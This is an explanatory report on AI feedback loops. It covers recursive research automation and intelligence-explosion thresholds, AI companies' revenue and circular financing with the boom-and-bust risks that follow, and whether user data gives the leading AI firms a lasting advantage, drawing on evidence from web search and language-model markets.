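| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance in combination with the loops above | Room to increase effective compute |
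|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so chip production needs only a little technical progress for its growth to accelerate. But each round includes building a factory, which takes time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion fades after a thousandfold gain, and slower growth through chip production follows.

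Forethought's 50% chance for software is higher than a product of 0.56 would suggest because it applies after AI has automated all the work in the loop and doesn't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply. If compute for experiments isn't a constraint, research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, and the return to research alone has to exceed 1 for gains to speed up.

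Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for that return, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure of 1 would put a fully automated loop on the boundary.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) derived the general condition in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a grid records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every stock, including itself, and growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. In simple cases, this eigenvalue is the percentage by which every flow rises when all the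 stocks rise by 1%.

Suppose a 1% gain in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip progress by 0.5%, while a 1% gain in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1%. The largest eigenvalue of this grid of effects is therefore 1.1, so progress in the pair accelerates, even though each loop alone, at 0.6, would fade. If the cross-effects were 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and the combined loop would fade too. Investment funded by AI revenue adds more entries to the grid.

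### How much does the threshold matter?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a very similar threshold by another route. His "recursive reproduction number" works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which counts the new infections that each case causes. It equals

χ × a / σ

where a is the boost that a gain in capability could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and integration into the next model, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder.

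Suppose a gain in AI capability could make research 30% more productive, but the company loses half of that gain because it can't check AI-written code fast enough. If research meanwhile becomes 20% harder, the ratio of the remaining gain to the added difficulty is 0.5 × 30 / 20 = 0.75. Hiring enough reviewers to keep 80% of the gain would raise the ratio to 1.2, above the threshold of 1, without any change in the AI.

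In the basic version of the model, more chips or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they also use up the available discoveries faster. A steep capability curve is therefore poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1. The delay before a gain feeds back also limits the speed of an explosion. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the developer adds.

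Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He set the time scale so that without feedback, AI would reach broad human-level competence (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) in 24 years. The peak values in the table follow from his formula.

| Feedback strength (a) | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
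| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the loop never comes close to the threshold, yet it brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third, the number barely passes 1 and falls back well before AGI, but the wait for AGI is almost half as long. So whether a loop crosses the threshold is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress. Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate different cases and did not estimate them from data, so the dates are not forecasts.

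He also simulated groups of developers and found that a group can have a reproduction number above 1 even when each member's own number is below 1, because the developers' discoveries help one another. In the simulations, developers who shared discoveries freely got from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, despite putting in 20% less effort. Copying can therefore speed up the whole field as well as narrow the gap between leader and follower.

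### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

An AI company could soon have a thousand times as much research labour and roughly the same number of chips. Whitfill and Wu asked how much that would help. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, here written σ, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. With equal weight on compute K and labour L, their standard formula for research effort is

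effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 1,000, effort becomes 266 times as large at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort only doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour has no effect without extra experiments.

An explosion driven by software alone is therefore possible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require discoveries to become easier so quickly that human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

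One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' labour from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the study measured how far the companies shifted towards compute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily stand in for compute.

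Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones, and such experiments get more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

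The lower estimate is based on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, in effect assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

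The higher estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 in their own theory, while 2.58 is above it.

Labour could still get around the bottleneck if small experiments predict the results of large ones. A company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the size can test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the limit, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small runs would keep raising it. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that, if they do, the available data would rule out an explosion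 driven by software alone.

### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of compute could also weaken the link from algorithms to capability. The calibration above assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, at any model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption against an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

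They built small language models and removed improvements from that period to see how much extra compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times. That left a 290-fold gap.

Most of the gap closed when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that switching to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements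 added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,400. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

If most progress comes from algorithms that help only in larger models, a research feedback loop running on a fixed set of chips would be much weaker. Researchers would get little benefit from these algorithms and might not even discover them, because the algorithms can look unremarkable in small tests.

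The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. An LSTM might also have performed better with different settings. The study does not cover recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the main finding and illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. If compute is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer buys more chips.

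They also reply that developers had more compute every year and so looked for algorithms that could exploit it. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for different algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but it depends on how many such algorithms remain to be found. Past progress is weak evidence of that, because the leading companies had no reason to look for them.

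### AI research inside OpenAI

These models leave so much open that direct evidence from AI companies is valuable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent labour for every day of human labour.

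Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but available compute had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. People still did nearly all the high-level planning and had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, followed in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks.

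Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed one task of each type and the chances were independent, agents would complete all three without help only 7% of the time. A growth spurt stalls this way because people end up spending their time on the tasks agents do worst.

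The doubling in the success rate is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. If they learn what agents are good at, the rate rises even when the agents stay the same. The rate understates the improvement if researchers start delegating harder work.

The source of the important ideas may be a better guide to how much of the loop AI has taken over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers responsible for the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked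 on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Anthropic has reported stronger results on research judgement. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making a good choice at a given decision point is a narrower skill than coming up with the idea for a new model, so the two companies' findings are compatible.

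OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would be as productive as the full team without agents, then agents raise output per person to about 1.7 times its previous level, well short of the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. The researchers would give up a smaller share of their compute than of their headcount, as one would expect if compute limits their work more than headcount does.

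None of these figures measures whether AI itself is improving faster. OpenAI's closest measure is its own version of the ECI, on which its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the difference may not reflect a real speed-up.

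The amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold over a few months of 2026, but progress on the index has not sped up to match. Bottlenecks could explain this. Delay could too, because most of that work came too late to shape models released by November. If delay is the main reason, scores should rise noticeably faster with models released in 2027. If they don't, and OpenAI's compute has kept growing, the case for bottlenecks will be much stronger.

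## Does commercial success pay for further gains?

AI developers can also improve their models by spending more on them, using money earned from earlier models. This loop could continue even if AI did not help researchers at all.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same equations for a single company, which buys compute with its revenue, and for a whole economy, which buys it out of gross domestic product. But a company can usually buy more chips without raising their price, whereas an economy that wants many more chips has to build factories and power stations, which takes resources away from other uses.

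### A company that lives on its revenue

In an invented example, ten times the compute brings a company three times the revenue, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is log 3 / log 10 ≈ 0.48. The company starts with $10 billion of chips and $10 billion of annual revenue, and spends all its revenue on more chips. For simplicity, chips never wear out, and chip prices and the company's algorithms stay the same.

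| Chips owned | Annual revenue | Compute added by a year's revenue | Outside money needed to double compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% | None |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 30% | $70 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $90 billion | 9% | $910 billion |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the growth rate to 30% of what it was. The company never stops growing, but to keep doubling its compute every year, it soon needs lenders or shareholders to pay for nearly all of it. If falling chip prices let a dollar buy 40% more compute each year, the company's compute would eventually grow by about 90% a year without outside money.

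Even a loop this weak can make acceleration self-sustaining when combined with the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds its 0.48 to the research loop's 0.56, and the sum of 1.04 is just above the threshold. Spending revenue on experiments and research agents would raise the total further. The condition assumes that spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue.

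A very rough estimate from real figures gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together grow about 13.5-fold a year. These rates imply an elasticity of ln 3 / ln 13.5 = 0.42, which would bring the sum to 0.98, just below the threshold. The calculation assumes that better models caused all the revenue growth, although some of it probably came from customers hearing about the products. It also gives little indication of how long it takes for revenue to produce a better model, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

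Revenue also captures only part of what AI is worth. According to a survey, the value consumers get from chatbots far exceeds what AI companies earn. When competition forces prices down, customers gain, but developers have less to spend on chips.

### The loop in a whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this loop for the world economy. AI automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. At every moment, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on chips, research on software, and other capital such as buildings. The planner tries to maximise the value of consumption over time, so it buys chips only if the future consumption they make possible is worth at least as much as the consumption people give up today.

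Building quickly costs extra. For ordinary capital, GATE uses the formula

cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where I is the amount of capital added, K is the existing stock and a sets the penalty for haste. If K is 100 and a is 1, adding 10 units costs 10.5, but adding 100 costs 150. GATE applies a similar penalty to compute. Tasks that AI can't yet do also hold back output, which limits the money available for the next round.

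An optional part of the model makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. Suppose the planner gives equal odds to four futures, in which automation stops at 30%, 50% or 70% of tasks or continues to 100%. Once AI has automated more than 30% of tasks, the first future is ruled out and the probability of full automation rises from 1/4 to 1/3. It rises to 1/2 after 50% and to 1 after 70%. Such uncertainty makes the planner invest less at first.

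In GATE, though, AI development always leads to full automation, so investors can be too cautious but never too optimistic, and the model can't produce a crash. It also has no competing companies, prices or interest rates. It can show how fast an economy might build AI if someone allocated resources well, but not how fast investors will pay for it.

So far, little of the money comes from growth that AI has caused. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Data-centre construction adds to GDP straight away, but that increase reflects spending on construction and isn't evidence that using AI has produced growth.

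### Customers' money and investors' money

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Costs therefore grew by about $4.1 billion, more than the increase in revenue of about $3.3 billion, and OpenAI was still spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned.

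Anthropic was much closer to paying its own way:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Company valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | Up to $1.02 trillion |
| Valuation divided by annualised revenue | 31 | 15 |

The revenue and margins aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's valuation is the top of the range it proposed for its stock market listing, from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Even so, investors were paying about twice as much for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue,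 a price based on what they expected the company to become.

A high valuation lets an AI company pay for compute by selling a smaller share of itself. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, which Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* describes as the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. The $11 billion covers one quarter's operating loss, and at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising it dilutes existing shareholders by less than 1%. At a quarter of that valuation, raising the same amount would dilute them by about 3.5%.

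Anthropic depends on expectations in another way, because it has committed itself to buying compute with revenue that it doesn't yet have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's listing documents that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its customers were therefore paying for most of its current compute. But Observer reports that Anthropic had also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 slightly exceeds that annualised revenue.

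The large cloud companies that build the data centres, known as hyperscalers, are borrowing heavily too. The Bank of England expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some are also raising money from shareholders. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

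### Circular financing

Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and its share price may rise as a result, which would make the next investment easier. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect exchanged them for a stake that it values at $10 billion, and nobody outside the two companies has paid anything yet.

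Such a deal can work out well for everyone if customers eventually pay enough for what the chips produce. If they don't, the chipmaker loses its investment and its customer at the same time.

Anthropic's listing documents contain examples of circular funding, in which a company's suppliers also invest in it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists large contracts with suppliers including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, and reports that some of the suppliers were investors or about to become investors. Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to partners including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. But it had earned $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so circular funding accounts for only part of its money.

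Guarantees also tie companies together. A separate entity can borrow to build a data centre while a hyperscaler promises to lease it or cover losses. This keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although the promise could still cost it a lot. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. It also says that Nvidia backs other companies in the supply chain in a similar way.

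The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Investors who can't see who has guaranteed whose debt can't easily tell which companies a failure would hurt, so they may pull back from all of them.

### How the loop can reverse

A reinforcing loop amplifies falls as well as rises. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explained that share prices depend on forecasts of strong AI earnings, and that those forecasts depend partly on continued access to financing. If investors lower their forecasts, AI companies have to pay more for financing and build less, which gives investors a reason to lower their forecasts again.

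Investors' expectations can change quickly without any change in the technology. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the discrepancy added to talk of a bubble. In a single week in November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost over $4 trillion in market value, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, though share prices later partly recovered. Some hedge funds had bought shares with borrowed money, and they made the swings larger as they tried to reduce that borrowing.

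The fall in share prices tested the loop but didn't set off a runaway decline. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that major share indices fell 4 to 6% over three months, with little effect on other markets. But in July, the Bank of England had estimated that a sharp correction could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*.

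The Bank thinks that demand for AI capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make each new data centre more expensive to finance. This balancing loop could slow the boom gently, or it could make investors reconsider.

Even a sharp fall in investment would leave existing chips in place. If a company owns 100 units of compute, buys 60 a year and loses 20 to wear, it has 140 units after a year. If it halves its purchases, it still has 110. The industry could therefore go through a financial crash and still have more compute a year later.

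### A model of boom and bust

A boom can also end without a panic. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, model a market with three stocks:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

The last term in the demand equation is sales, which use up demand and attract investment. The parameter α governs both effects. Investment takes time to become supply, so supply keeps growing after sales have started to use up demand. Sales then drop, investment falls too, and supply shrinks until demand recovers and the cycle starts again.

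With Roman and Bertolotti's settings and a market size of 100, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and goes through booms and busts indefinitely if α is higher. The upper threshold is inversely proportional to market size, so in a market about five times as large, the booms and busts would start at an α of 0.001. Growth can therefore destabilise a market even if investors respond to sales as before.

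Roman and Bertolotti then linked ten technologies, each to about five others, so that success in one enlarged the market for its neighbours. They kept α at 0.001. When success spread slowly between technologies, at a rate of 0.001, demand overshot and then settled. At 0.005, demand went through irregular booms and busts and eventually collapsed to zero. Two runs that began with a difference in demand of 0.01 soon diverged, so nobody could have predicted the timing of a bust far in advance. Booms and busts began at lower rates in networks with a few highly connected hubs, which resemble an industry where many companies depend on Nvidia.

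The parameters are illustrative, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely an AI crash is. Roman and Bertolotti compare its output with the market for non-fungible tokens (NFTs, digital certificates of ownership), but many different models can produce a similar jagged line. The demand equation also fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. A cloud company that has just built enough data centres may stop ordering for a while, but a business that pays for a coding agent this month will probably need it next month. The model also has no debt, share prices or beliefs, so it leaves out the financial links that worry the Bank. Adding them could well make the swings larger.

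### The industry's pace and the order of the companies

The revenue loop explains the pace of the whole industry fairly well. High expectations let many developers buy compute at once, years before revenue from customers could have covered the cost. If expectations fell, these developers would all slow down together, and the Bank warns that trouble at one company can make it harder for others to finance similar projects.

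The revenue loop explains much less well which company leads. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, but in 2026 its sales overtook OpenAI's, partly because of its coding tool. A strict revenue loop would have made that very difficult, because the company with more customers would have bought more compute and pulled further ahead. Anthropic could catch up because investors paid for its compute before it had the revenue to do so. They are now doing the same for OpenAI, which has less revenue than Anthropic but a higher valuation.

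Rivals also finance and pay each other. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, but both supply it with compute and agreed to buy its shares. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Those developers would be helping to fund Anthropic's next model while using the current one to catch up.

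A crash could make revenue matter more to how the companies rank. If outside funding had stopped in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by about half or draw on its savings. Anthropic could have carried on almost unchanged, at least until its compute commitments outgrew its revenue and its $131 billion.

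## Do more users make the leading AI system better?

Customers give an AI company money and a record of what they asked for and how they reacted to the answers. If the company uses that record to improve its product, the product may attract more customers, who leave more records. People in the industry call this loop a flywheel, but they use the word for at least four mechanisms, and a company that benefits from one may get nothing from the others.

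A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each buyer as more people buy it. *United States v. Microsoft*, an analysis of the antitrust case over Windows, distinguishes direct network effects, as in a telephone network, from indirect ones that work through complementary products. When more people buy Windows computers, programmers have more reason to write Windows software, which makes the computers more useful. In two other mechanisms, a company learns from its customers' data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning about a single user.

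| Mechanism | Example | Who gains when one person uses the product more |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network effect | Telephone network | Everyone who wants to reach that person |
| Indirect network effect | Windows and its software | Other users, once developers respond |
| Learning across users | Traffic predictions in Google Maps | All users |
| Learning about one user | A thermostat that learns its owner's habits | Only that person |

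Direct network effects are weak for a chatbot, because someone who asks it for a recipe doesn't get a better answer if a neighbour uses it too. Indirect network effects depend largely on which technical standards developers adopt. The usual argument that more users make the leading AI system better is based on the data they provide.

### When a lead in data protects the leader

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. Each product has a basic quality plus an improvement that depends on how many periods of customer data its company has collected. The winner of each period serves all the customers and collects another period of data. Both companies know this, so either may sell below cost now to get data that will be valuable later.

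The entrant wins if its basic quality exceeds the incumbent's by at least L(incumbent) − L(entrant), where

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ × f(N + 1) + δ² × f(N + 2) + …]

Here N is the number of periods of data a company already has, f is the value this data adds for customers, and δ is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. L is therefore a weighted average of the value data will add if the company wins from now on.

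Suppose each period of data adds 1 unit of value until the product stops improving. The incumbent has five periods of data, the entrant has none, and δ is 0.9.

| Data stops helping after | Incumbent's current advantage from data | Extra basic quality the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 2 | 0.29 |
| 5 periods | 5 | 1.31 |
| 10 periods | 5 | 2.82 |
| 20 periods | 5 | 4.24 |
| Never | 5 | 5.00 |

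In the last four rows, the incumbent has the same data and the same current advantage, but its protection varies almost fourfold. If learning stops after five periods, the incumbent has nothing left to learn and the entrant can catch up completely, so the entrant can afford to sell at a loss until then. If learning never stops, the head start keeps its full value. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robotics and also treats the length of the learning curve as central to whether companies will pool their data.

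If both products had to be free, the entrant could not attract customers with a discount. They would compare only today's products, so the entrant would need the full advantage in the middle column. An entrant that learns more from each customer can win with a worse basic product. In the second row, if each period of data added 2 units to the entrant's product instead of 1, it would win even with a basic product 2.3 units worse than the incumbent's.

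In the model, methods that need less data help entrants once both companies' products are improving with data, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead. But if neither company has enough data for it to be useful yet, such methods make the incumbent's lead matter sooner. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion, but on the grounds that companies rich in data also tend to own other assets that make better AI more valuable to them.

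### Learning about one user

The same formula applies to learning about one user, except that N counts how many times that customer has used the product. A person who has used the incumbent's product for five periods loses 5 units of value by leaving. This loss is a switching cost, and it grows with use even if the company charges no exit fee.

But a new customer has no history with either company. If both learn equally fast, the incumbent has no advantage in winning that customer, even if it already serves a billion others. Learning about individuals therefore helps a company keep its customers but not win new ones.

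Unlike short-sighted customers, those who anticipate the switching cost know that each purchase from the winner weakens the rival's future offer to them, so they demand a lower price now. Hagiu and Wright found that the winning company therefore earns less from learning about individual users than from learning across users.

A product that learns in both ways can have a true network effect. Someone who expects to become attached to a product wants it to keep improving, so they prefer the one they expect other people to choose. These expectations can decide which of two competing products wins, even if both are free. Still, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

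### Evidence from web search

Search engines have learned from clicks for decades. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it used. More data about rare queries improved its results. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data and accounted for the overall difference in quality between search engines. With enough data, the small engine's algorithm could produce results about as good as Google's, according to a 2023 draft of the study.

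In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked how important data is compared with habit and users' opinions of quality. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

When the researchers made one group of Google users choose a default search engine, only 1.2% picked Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then choose again. At $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those who switched kept Bing after the payments ended. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

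A third group was offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Of the 81% who accepted, almost half were still using Bing two months later. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had been too lazy. Habit therefore matters, but many Google users had also never learned what Bing was like.

Allcott and colleagues measured the value of data by following 43,991 search terms new to Bing and tracking how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Their fitted curve implies that the first thousand searches for a term raise the click rate by about 4.7 percentage points and the next thousand by only 0.6 points. If Bing had access to Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

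The returns to data are close to logarithmic, so each doubling of data improves quality by roughly the same amount. A search engine with eight times its rival's data is three doublings ahead, and its lead in quality stays about the same if both grow at the same rate.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the American desktop market for Google and Bing, including the effect of market share on data and of data on quality:

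| Simulated change | Google's market share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% |
| Everyone knows this and chooses actively | 75.7% |
| Bing receives Google's data | 88.9% |
| All of these changes together | 75.6% |

The data loop magnified other changes in market share by only about 1%, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.01. The loop was weak because extra data improved the search results only slightly and users hardly reacted to quality. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

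Allcott and colleagues consider their estimate of the value of data more speculative than their other findings because it depends on strong assumptions. It also comes only from new search terms on one search engine. Their estimate of users' reaction to quality is imprecise, and the true drop could have been as large as 9 points. But even if users reacted as strongly as the experiment's results allow, data mattered much less than users' beliefs and inattention.

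These results are compatible with those of Klein and colleagues. Additional data improves a small search engine more than it improves Bing, which already has a lot. A lack of data could therefore keep out a newcomer even though it explains little of Google's lead over Bing.

Two other studies suggest that simple learning curves can understate the advantage of size. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo search data that knowing more about each user made learning across users more efficient. *Competing Bandits* (2020), a theoretical paper, considers companies that must try uncertain options to learn. These trials temporarily make the product slightly worse, and under competition, even a small drop in quality can drive away the users a company needs to learn from. A rival with a little more data can then take most of the market.

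Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, draws a different lesson from Google's search monopoly, arguing that market power increasingly comes from controlling where future data will flow rather than from owning a large stock of it. The experiment partly supports this view. By paying to be the default search engine, Google secures users' future searches and keeps them from finding out that they might like Bing.

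### Do customers of language models switch?

Business customers try new language models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early analysis by the economist Andrey Fradkin, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. New models' user numbers rose rapidly and then levelled off within weeks.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended that work with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that users who switch to a new model often stay with the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed mainly to add new use.

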